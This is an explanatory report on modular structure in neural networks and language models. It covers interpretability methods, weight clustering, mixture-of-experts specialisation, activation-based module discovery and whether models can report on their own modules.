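# Modular structure in neural networks, and whether models can use and report it

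## What a module is, and what it would mean for a model to use one

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called its weights. It is modular to the extent that different parts perform different functions. In this report, a *module* is a set of units that serves one function and that researchers can remove or reuse with little effect on other functions. The idea came to machine learning from the study of brains, where the standard evidence for it is a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one region impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to a different region does the reverse.

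Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks of a design called the transformer. Nobody assigns functions to their parts by hand. Training adjusts all the weights together to make the model better at predicting text, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether this produces separable parts. They may also ask whether the network reuses such parts across tasks, and whether the model can report on them. Answering yes to any one of these questions does not settle the other two.

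### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The capital of France is", it turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the final token's vector into a score for every token that might come next, and "Paris" should score highest. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by one MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", an older and simpler kind of network).

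The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier heads and blocks. Because a result stays in the stream until a later part cancels it, a head in layer 3 can feed an MLP block in layer 40 directly.

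An *attention head* moves information between positions. In the example, a head might carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model must produce its answer. An *MLP block* processes each position separately. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, these blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights. Each block has a hidden layer of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a single number, its activity, from the stream, and the block writes back a vector that depends on all these activities.

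Here, "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block, rather than a single neuron. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models, which each have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A finding about modules at one of these scales may not hold at the other.

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, whereas a *feature* is a direction in the space of activations, a fixed pattern across many numbers that represents some property, such as the text being in French. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, which seems appropriately cautious. Researchers turned to features because single neurons were hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it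 has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. To find features, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that approximates the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This approximation loses a good deal of information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with approximations from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

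### Four things people call a module

Some authors define a module by its wiring, as a group of units with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested how much can be inferred about function from such wiring. They built networks from two densely wired groups of 25 neurons, gave each group its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the groups. Their index of structural modularity has a maximum of 0.5 in this set-up. Even at values above 0.4, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between the groups were left.

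Others use "module" to mean a group of neurons that are active together. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts a model's neurons into 10 to 20 groups and labels each group based on the texts that activate it most, with names such as "Algorithmic Programming". These labels describe when the neurons are active, but they don't show what the model would lose without them.

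Selective damage is the stricter criterion, and double dissociation requires it. A group meets this criterion if removing the group impairs one function but leaves the others intact.

The last property is reuse, where the same part does the same job wherever the job comes up. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, treat specialisation and reuse as separate properties, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained small networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum, then located and deleted the weights needed for the first. In a simple feedforward network, accuracy fell to 20 percent on the first sum but was still 94 percent on the second. The network had, in effect, learned addition twice, so it showed specialisation with almost no reuse.

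### The tools

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a text is about chemistry. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information. But the model may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

*Ablation* sets the activity of units to zero or to its average and measures what the model can no longer do. Removing a large enough set of almost any units does harm, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the loss beyond what the random set causes.

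*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity instead of deleting it. For example, researchers run the model on "the capital of Italy is" and store the activations. They then run it on "the capital of France is", but replace one component's activity with its stored activity from the first run. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method gives no information about the parts of the model that handle what the prompts have in common, such as those that make the answer a city.

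Patching takes a fresh run for every unit, which is slow for 300,000 neurons. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a unit's activity changes:

estimated effect = (activity in the other run − activity in this run) × gradient

Suppose a neuron has activity 2 on the French prompt and 5 on the Italian one, and the score for "Paris" falls by 0.1 for each extra unit of activity. The estimated change in the score is 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. This is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activity, which it rarely does in a real network. Li and Subramani use a version that averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. Researchers then take the highest-scoring units as a candidate *circuit*, the small subset causally responsible for a behaviour, and check it by ablation.

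Researchers often compare the circuits of two tasks by computing their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 neurons with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. Chance alone produces some overlap. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of all neurons would have an overlap of about 0.05.

### Eight neurons and two tasks

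These criteria can give different results even in a very small network. Suppose a network has eight neurons and performs two tasks, one at a time. In task A, it receives the brightness of a light and has to return it. In task B, it does the same with the loudness of a sound. Each input is a whole number n from 1 to 3. During task A, all eight neurons take the value n. During task B, the odd-numbered neurons take the value n and the even-numbered ones take −n. The output for task A is the average of the eight values. For task B, the network flips the sign of the even-numbered neurons' values before averaging, so the output is always correct in both tasks.

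Suppose also that neurons 1 to 4 get their input from one bank of input units and neurons 5 to 8 from another, with a copy of both signals in each bank. Someone who groups the neurons by wiring will find 1–4 and 5–8. Someone who groups them by activity, over an equal mix of the two tasks, will find the odd neurons and the even neurons: within each group the activities move in perfect step, and between the groups the correlation is zero. Neither grouping has anything to do with which task a neuron serves, as ablation makes clear for n = 2:

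| Ablation | Output in task A (correct: 2) | Output in task B (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Neurons 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| All odd neurons | 1 | 1 |
| The shared average, subtracted from every neuron | 0 | 2 |
| The alternating plus-minus pattern, subtracted | 2 | 0 |

Removing any set of neurons takes away the same share of the answer in both tasks, so no neuron belongs to task A or to task B. A probe can still identify which task is running without error, because the eight activities add up to at least 8 in task A and to 0 in task B. The sign of neuron 2 alone is also enough. The same can be true of language models on a larger scale. In *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), a probe identifies the subject of a text with more than 85 percent accuracy in models that have no neurons dedicated to any subject.

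The last two rows of the table still show a double dissociation when we remove a pattern across all eight neurons instead of a set of neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of modularity. In unit-level modularity, functions occupy different neurons. In orthogonal modularity, they separate only after a rotation of the activation space. Linear modularity also allows patterns that are not at right angles. Saha, Bergen and Khosla found functions separated by pattern rather than by neuron in trained networks too. For one pair of tasks in a small recurrent network, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 for sets of neurons, 0.37 after the best rotation and 0.47 for the linear version. With a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activity), the index was already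 0.59 for sets of neurons. They scored the results on data the search had not used, which matters because a search over rotations has much more freedom to find a separation than a search over neurons.

Reuse is just as easy to misjudge. Both tasks in the toy network depend on all eight neurons, so their Jaccard overlap counted in neurons is 1, which suggests complete reuse. But the overlap counted in connections is 0, because each connection from an input to a neuron carries either brightness or loudness. Csordás and colleagues work with weights for this reason, since two separate computations may happen to pass through the same neuron. Real reuse would require a third task, such as deciding whether the light is brighter than 2, that relied on the same pattern as task A.

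### Three grades of access

Suppose a model contains a module, for example one for addition, and uses it for both prices and times of day. In what sense does the model have access to that module?

In the weakest sense, a model *uses* a module when its computation runs through it, and ablating the module makes the model worse at both kinds of sum. The toy network has this sort of access to its two patterns, but nobody would say it knows about them.

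A stronger sense is that the model's *answers carry information about the module*. Suppose the toy network had a printer that printed "task A" whenever the eight activities added up to more than 4. The printout would always be right, but anyone who saw that the input was a light could tell the task too. To rule out such cases, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require *privileged access*, meaning that the report has to depend on something in the internal state that the input does not reveal. They add that this is still not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew beyond a certain size could detect real tampering quite reliably without being introspection in that sense.

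In the strongest sense, the model *represents the module as an object*. It has an internal state about the module (a second-order representation), and it can name the module, group it with others and say how two modules differ, as it can with cities or animals. Reading a hidden state does not qualify, since every layer of a transformer does that. Singh and colleagues suggest some signs that would count as evidence of such a second-order state. The state should respond to the whole range of cases that its supposed content covers, other processes should use it as information about the model's own processing, and its content should be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. Researchers dispute whether any experiment has yet found such a state. The idea predates language models. Dennett (1993), in *Learning & Labeling*, discusses Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith's proposal that a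 mind enriches itself by representing again, in a new form, what it has already represented.

Using a module is like calling a function in a program, and representing the module as an object is like having a description of that function. Singh and colleagues also draw this comparison with programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values and functions in its memory, while a program with *reflection* can also obtain descriptions of them. For instance, a Python program can call a function that computes sales tax, and it can also retrieve that function's name, list of inputs and source text, and so find that another function takes the same inputs. Smith (1982), in *Procedural reflection in programming languages*, worked out how to build a system that reasons about its own processes in this way.

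The designers of a reflective language build in a facility for describing its own code and make sure that the description matches the code that runs. A transformer has no such facility. Later layers can read activations from the residual stream, but the weights never enter the stream. If a model can describe a module stored in its weights, it must have learned to do so in training, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the description is true.

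Modularity bears on analogy, abstraction and extrapolation because each seems to require something that exists apart from the examples it was learned from. Drawing an analogy means carrying a structure from familiar items to new ones, which would be easier if the structure were stored separately from the items. Extrapolation could benefit directly from reuse. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that has to compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. The sum c + d takes larger values than a does, so a single shared multiplier would be trained on larger numbers than a × b alone supplies, and would then handle a × b over a wider range. For analogy and extrapolation, the model would only need to use the module. Abstraction in the fuller sense, where a model notices that two problems have the same form and can say what the form is, appears to require the model to treat the module itself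 as something it can compare, although it might instead compare the two problems without examining its own workings.

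## Evidence from the weights: are connections clustered?

The simplest way to look for modules is to search, using only the weights, for groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest of the network. Researchers can do this without running the network.

### Scoring a partition

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat a network as a weighted graph in which each neuron is a node. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one.

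A neuron's *degree* is the total weight of its edges. To score a division of the neurons into clusters, Filan and colleagues compute the *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all clusters of (weight of the edges leaving the cluster ÷ sum of the degrees in the cluster)

If two clusters each have internal edges with a total weight of 8 and are joined by edges with a total weight of 2, the degrees in each cluster sum to 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, because every internal edge adds to the degree of two neurons. The n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18, or about 0.22. Dividing this by the number of clusters gives about 0.11, the average share of a cluster's total degree that comes from edges leaving it. A random split into equal clusters would give a share of about 0.5 for two clusters and 0.75 for four.

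The n-cut divides by degrees because otherwise the smallest cut would often just separate one weakly connected neuron from the rest. With the division, a single-neuron cluster adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any cluster can add, because all of the neuron's edges lead out of the cluster.

There are too many partitions to try them all, so researchers use *spectral clustering* to find a good one. The algorithm builds a matrix, the normalised Laplacian, from the edge weights and degrees. To find k clusters, it takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and neurons with strong connections between them tend to get similar numbers. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, and the second is positive in one cluster and negative in the other. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neurons with similar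 numbers. The resulting partition is usually good, but it is not guaranteed to be the best.

### Trained image classifiers

A low n-cut isn't enough to show that training organised the network, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easier to cut than one with equal weights, even if the large ones are in random places. Filan and colleagues therefore compared the trained network with untrained networks and with copies of itself in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but changes their arrangement.

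This design comes from an earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper superseded. Its networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified small images. A final phase of training *pruned* them, setting 90 percent of the weights to zero. Some also used *dropout*, which turns off random neurons at each training step. Each row of the table gives the average n-cut for ten pruned networks. Each network was divided into four clusters and compared with 320 shuffled copies.

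| Training data | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all their shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Small photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Small photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |
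| Random images, labels not learned | No | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, labels memorised | No | 1.88 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

Untrained networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, so every row shows a lower n-cut than before training. Much of the drop comes from pruning alone, because a graph with fewer connections is easier to cut. The networks that failed to learn their random labels went from 2.34 before pruning to 2.09 after it, and their shuffled copies had n-cuts just as low.

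Learning increases clustering beyond that, and dropout increases it further. The effect of dropout was surprising because it should encourage each neuron to rely on many others instead of a few. The last row complicates efforts to infer functions from the weights. Networks that memorised 3,000 random images with random labels were about as clustered as those that had learned to recognise clothing, even though the random data contained no skills or subjects.

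The effects are also small. An n-cut of 1.84 over four clusters means that edges leading out of a cluster account for, on average, 46 percent of its total degree. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic".

The 2021 paper used twelve clusters and a wider range of networks. Six well-known image classifiers, from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller convolutional networks (which slide small filters across an image) gave less consistent results. Pruning did not make them more clustered than their shuffled copies, and a mid-sized VGG network was typically more clustered than its copies only after training with both dropout and pruning.

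Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters arise because parts of a network compute different things. They placed two digits side by side in each image. Some networks had to give the last digit of the sum, which rewards reading each half separately. For others, both halves showed the same digit and the task was to name it. The adding networks' n-cuts were below those of their shuffled copies by a wider margin, as one would expect if separate computations produce clusters, but they were not lower than the other networks' n-cuts in absolute terms.

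### Separating the clusters on purpose

These networks were all image classifiers. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also tested language models. They measured clustering more directly, as the share of a layer's squared weights that connect neurons in the same cluster. With two clusters, the score would be 0.5 by chance and 1 if the clusters were completely separate. Spectral clustering of an ordinary image classifier gave only 0.6, and the score fell as the number of clusters rose. Results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar. They call these clusters "highly enmeshed", which also describes the older results well.

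Ordinary training leaves the clusters entangled, so Golechha and colleagues assigned neurons to clusters in advance, more or less arbitrarily, and added a *clusterability loss* that favours weight inside the clusters over weight between them. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly, with every part of the network completely separated into clusters. In image classifiers, the circuit for recognising a given class of object had on average 61 percent more parameters after ordinary training than after training with the clusterability loss.

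It is less clear whether the clusters took on different jobs, and the versions of the paper differ on this. An earlier version reported that they did: in one image classifier, a single cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and in a separated GPT-2, most predictions needed only one or two of the four clusters. In the later version, however, Golechha and colleagues report that the separated models do not specialise more by task than ordinary ones, although their circuits are smaller. The two findings are compatible, because cutting the connections between clusters lets each one work without the others, but each may still do a little of every task.

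Other training methods can also push a network towards separate clusters. Filan and colleagues penalised the eigenvalues that spectral clustering relies on. In a small pruned digit classifier, this lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy also fell from 93.4 to 89.6 percent. Liu and colleagues based their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, on the fact that long connections use more of a brain's resources. The method, described in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection in proportion to its length times its absolute weight. A connection of weight 0.5 over a distance of 4 therefore gets the same penalty as one of weight 2 over a distance of 1. Gradient descent can shrink the weight of a long connection but cannot move a neuron closer to its partners, so the method also swaps the positions of neurons during training.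 *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) summarises the method as "L1 + Local + Swap", where L1 is the ordinary penalty on absolute weights. The resulting modules are visible in a drawing of the network, which makes them easier to find, but their functions still need separate tests.

### Do experts specialise by subject or by word?

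Many large language models now come with a division into parts. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, an MLP block consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Engineers adopted the design mainly because it saves computation, but an expert is an obvious candidate for a module, since the router runs it or leaves it out as a unit. (Researchers can also divide an ordinary MLP block into experts after training.)

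Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, studied a standard model with 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts that the router favoured, and the groups were categories like prepositions, proper names and definite articles rather than subjects like medicine and law. When they kept only the quarter of the experts that the router used most for a given subject, average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell by about 10 percentage points. A subject in this model therefore seems to draw on most of the experts.

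Context also matters, and more so in later layers. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out that the router is a single matrix multiplication, so tokens with similar vectors in the residual stream must go to similar experts. In early layers, that vector mostly reflects the word itself, while in later layers it also reflects the surrounding text. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The two uses activated largely the same experts in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers. But they also found unrelated texts that activate nearly identical experts in deep layers, so the "apple" result does not show that later experts specialize by subject. They conclude that explaining experts is at least as hard as explaining the vectors that the router takes as input.

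Some experts seem to favour a type of task. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on sentiment analysis, MMLU and mathematics, and found strong preferences in only a minority of experts. Giving these experts less weight in a DeepSeek model lowered accuracy on the sentiment test from 60.8 to 55.6 percent, while giving them more weight raised it to 62.4 percent. Calling them modules would also require evidence that the same change leaves other abilities intact.

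A third possibility is that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than in subjects or word types. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from texts where each was highly active. They then tested the descriptions on new texts. A typical task was closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They found that single neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in ordinary MLP blocks, especially when the router picks a small fraction of the experts.

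Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, agree that the jobs are narrow but find that each expert has several unrelated ones. For every expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted the router's choice, and they sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model. An expert's features are therefore somewhat more alike than under random assignment, but they still cover many subjects.

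Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons for this. First, two jobs that rarely come up together interfere little with each other, so one expert can do both. Second, training usually penalises the router for using some experts more than others. If each training step contains only a few subjects, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. The disagreement with Herbst and colleagues may be due to method, because studying the texts on which an expert is most active could reveal its main job but miss the others.

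The most convincing explanation so far for the conflicting results comes from studying individual neurons inside the experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six models by how much they contribute to their layer's output on a given kind of text, such as medicine or code, and took the top 6.25 percent. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Many of the top neurons for one kind of text were not top neurons for any other kind, and 66 to 83 percent of these exclusive neurons were in a minority of experts that held more than their share. The router also sent more of that kind of text to those experts, which explains why some studies find subject preferences.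 But the same experts also hold neurons for other kinds of text, which explains why other studies find no clear boundaries.

The format of a text matters as well as its content. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text in the same subject or language, the overlap averaged 35 percent, compared with more than 60 percent within the same format.

Subject experts do emerge if training favours them. *EMO* describes a model of the same name in which all tokens of a document must choose from one shared pool of experts, though different documents can have different pools. Without any subject labels, the experts form groups that correspond to topics such as health or US politics, and keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers scores by about 1 percentage point instead of 10. The complete model performs about as well as the standard one, although it scores slightly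 lower on several tests (for example, 12.0 against 13.9 percent on school mathematics problems). Wang, Bhagia and Min conclude that a model has to learn this kind of modularity in training, and that selecting experts more cleverly afterwards cannot recover it.

### From wiring to function

Weights contain some information about function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan et al., 2021) divided networks by their weights alone and found groups of neurons that were important to the network's performance and coherent in what they responded to. Clustering the weights may therefore be a useful way to choose which groups to test.

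However, clusters in the weights do not always match distinct functions. The networks that memorised random labels had clusters in their weights but no recognisable functions to go with them. Functions can also be more clearly separated than the wiring. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a recurrent network, one that feeds its activity back into itself, trained with an objective that pushes two groups of neurons to carry different information. The wiring's *modularity index*, the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance, was only 0.088, compared with about zero without that objective. The correlations between the neurons' activities showed a stronger division into the same two groups.

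In transformers, it also isn't obvious what the edges of the graph should be. In a simple image classifier, an edge is a weight between adjacent layers. Two attention heads have no such weight between them and communicate only through the residual stream, which every later component also reads. Researchers can calculate an effective connection by multiplying the first head's output weights by the second head's input weights, but this gives a value for every pair. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Researchers have to decide which of these connections count, and the clusters depend on that decision. A connection with a high calculated strength may also carry little information if the first head rarely writes anything the second one reads.

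*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) presents one such graph for GPT-2. Its main part has 717 links between 133 heads and splits into five communities, with a modularity index of 0.283. That index means little by itself, since community searches find some modularity even in random graphs. The placement of heads with known functions is more informative. GPT-2's five induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, were in the same community in each of ten runs. Of three other heads that copy a person's name into the answer when a sentence calls for it, two were also in that community in every run and one never was.

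## Evidence from activity: which neurons are active together?

To build a graph from a model's weights, researchers have to decide what counts as a connection. They can avoid that decision by running the model on many inputs, recording every neuron's activity and grouping neurons with similar activity, but they then have to decide how to define similarity.

### Same inputs or same effects?

Suppose one neuron responds to French text and another to German text, but both make the model more likely to end the sentence. A third neuron also responds to French text, but it makes the word "le" more likely. Grouping these neurons by input puts the two French ones together, while grouping them by effect puts the first two together and leaves the third on its own.

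In *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested whether grouping neurons by what they call upstream similarity gives the same clusters as grouping them by downstream similarity. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They measured upstream similarity by how strongly two neurons' activities vary together across images, and by whether changes to the same pixels affect both. They measured downstream similarity by whether two neurons push the outputs in similar directions, and by whether the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other. For each measure, they searched for the clusters with the highest modularity index.

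The upstream measures mostly produced clusters of neurons similar to one another's, as did the downstream measures. But a layer's upstream clusters gave little information about its downstream clusters. The two kinds of clusters differed slightly more in 500 untrained networks, so training brings them closer together, but only slightly.

These experiments may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clustered. Lange and colleagues found that dropout makes the neurons within a cluster near-copies of each other, perhaps because the copies can replace neurons that are switched off during training. This raises the modularity index even if the clusters do not perform different functions.

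### Experts inside an ordinary transformer

Most studies of language models start from upstream similarity. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, asked whether an ordinary transformer contains groups of neurons like the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. They used a method called MoEfication to divide the neurons in each MLP block of T5, an older Google language model, into 16 experts. MoEfication aims to put neurons that are often active together into the same expert. It only labels the neurons, so the model's computation doesn't change.

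They then tested whether neurons with similar functions were in the same experts. They used 576 narrow functions, of which 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved telling true statements of a certain type from false ones, and 8 were language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each function, they measured how well each neuron's peak activity on a text predicted the right answer, and marked the best 1 percent of neurons in each layer. An expert counted as functional if the chance of it getting that many marked neurons by random placement was below 1 in 1,000. The table gives the share of experts that were functional.

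| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained T5, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the random groups passed the test for word senses, so passing it is weak evidence that a group's neurons belong together. The test assumes that the best neurons for one pair of senses are unrelated to the best neurons for another. In a trained model, the same neurons are often among the best for many pairs, so a group can pass just by containing a few of them. The MoEfication experts did only a little better than random groups on word senses, but much better on tasks.

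To test whether the model depends on these experts, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the ones whose neurons best predicted the answers in four tasks. Noise in about 3 percent of the model's experts, all in the last four layers, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. With more noise, disrupting whole experts did more damage than disrupting the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that the neurons in an expert work together. But the researchers chose experts that were useful across several tasks and measured the damage only on tasks of the same kind. A double dissociation would also require that the model can still handle word senses or facts after the damage.

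They also trained T5 from scratch and compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The experts' ranking by how well they predicted a function had mostly settled after about 15 percent of training, when the correlation between successive checkpoints reached 0.9. The ranking of single neurons took until about 75 percent. They conclude that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and that the functions of individual neurons settle later. Part of the difference is expected because an expert's score is an average over many neurons, and averages fluctuate less. But scores for random groups of neurons are also averages, and their ranking settled more slowly than the experts'. The experts were identified in the finished model, so nobody could have picked out these groups early in training.

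Researchers can also predict which neurons will be active together without running the model. A neuron's activity depends on how well the residual stream matches its input weights, called its *key vector*, so neurons with similar key vectors tend to respond to the same inputs. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, clustered the key vectors in one or two layers into experts, typically 64 per layer. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on particular tasks) while running only the quarter or half of the experts whose average key vector best matched each input.

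Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL with clusters of its neurons as experts, which raised the average score on eight language tasks from 84.6 with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.5. The gain was larger when they trained a small T5 on six tasks at once, from 65.7 to as much as 73.3. Experts made of random neurons did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the clusters contain some information about function. The benefit came during learning, since the gain remained when all the neurons were run again after fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the experts had kept out neurons that interfere with the new task.

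### Sorting every neuron into one module

Zhang and colleagues started from a list of functions, whereas Yu, Li and colleagues (*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, 2026) tried to discover the functions as well, by sorting neurons and texts at the same time. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Qwen2.5 is an open model from Alibaba.

They record activity in a matrix with one row for each neuron in the model's MLP blocks and one column for each text. An entry is the neuron's average absolute activity over the tokens of the text, rescaled so that each neuron has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across texts. An entry of 2 therefore means that the neuron is much more active on this text than it usually is. A module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts, and every neuron and every text must belong to exactly one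 module. The method looks for the division into K modules with the highest score:

score = (average entry over all neuron–text pairs in the same module) × balance

balance = K ÷ (sum over modules of 1 ÷ (number of neurons × number of texts))

The balance is the harmonic mean of the module sizes. Without it, the best division tends to be one huge module and several tiny ones. With eight neurons and eight texts, two modules of 4 × 4 have a balance of 16, but modules of 7 × 7 and 1 × 1 have a balance of 2 ÷ (1/49 + 1) = 1.96. The lopsided division would score higher only if its average entry were more than eight times as high.

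There are too many possible divisions to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a rough one, such as the result of K-means, and improves it in alternating steps. It holds the groups of texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module where the score is highest. It then holds the groups of neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It stops when a full round moves nothing. No single move can improve the final division, though a better division may exist.

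The table compares the results with other clustering methods for the largest model and ten modules. Balance and score are in millions.

| Method | Average entry inside modules | Balance | Score | Text categories predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.64 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.38 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.52 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
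| Alternating reassignment | 0.70 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

The higher score is expected, because this is the only method in the table designed to maximise it. The last column is a more independent measure. It shows how often a simple classifier correctly identified which of seven categories (coding, mathematics, translation and so on) a new text belonged to, using only the average activity of each of the ten modules. Guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. With ten modules, the method beat the best of five rivals by between 0.7 and 2 percentage points, depending on the model. Like any probe, the classifier doesn't show what information the model itself uses.

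Yu and colleagues named some modules after a type of text rather than a skill. In a run with five modules, one was for short, direct queries and another was for non-English text. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that format affects which neurons matter. In the 3-billion-weight model, the programming module had more neurons in layer 23 than in any other layer, while the neurons of a module for simple information requests were concentrated in layers 1 and 2.

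When Yu and colleagues raised the number of modules in this model from 10 to 20, "Algorithmic Programming" split into several narrower modules, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and system programming. The writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's functions form a hierarchy.

### Would the method find modules anywhere?

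Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to only one module, which they describe as a simplification meant to capture the neuron's main function. This rule also guarantees that the method returns separate modules, even if the network has none.

Suppose a network that reads weather reports has 100 neurons, each most active at its own temperature between 1 and 100 degrees. Their preferences form a continuous range with no boundaries, but a method that must produce ten modules will still cut the range into ten blocks of neighbouring neurons. If it must produce 20, it will cut each block in two, which creates a hierarchy. A chart of the result would show high activity inside the modules and low activity outside them, as the charts for Qwen2.5 do.

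The easiest control that could help rule this out is to shuffle each neuron's activity across the texts, which leaves only noise, and run the method again. Qwen2.5 would almost certainly pass this test. Yu and colleagues used 7,000 texts to find the modules, so ten equal modules would have 700 texts each. A shuffled neuron's average over 700 texts would typically be within 0.04 of zero, and picking the best of ten modules would raise it to about 0.06. Regrouping the texts as well would add a little more, but the result would still be far below 0.70, so the neurons do share preferences for certain texts.

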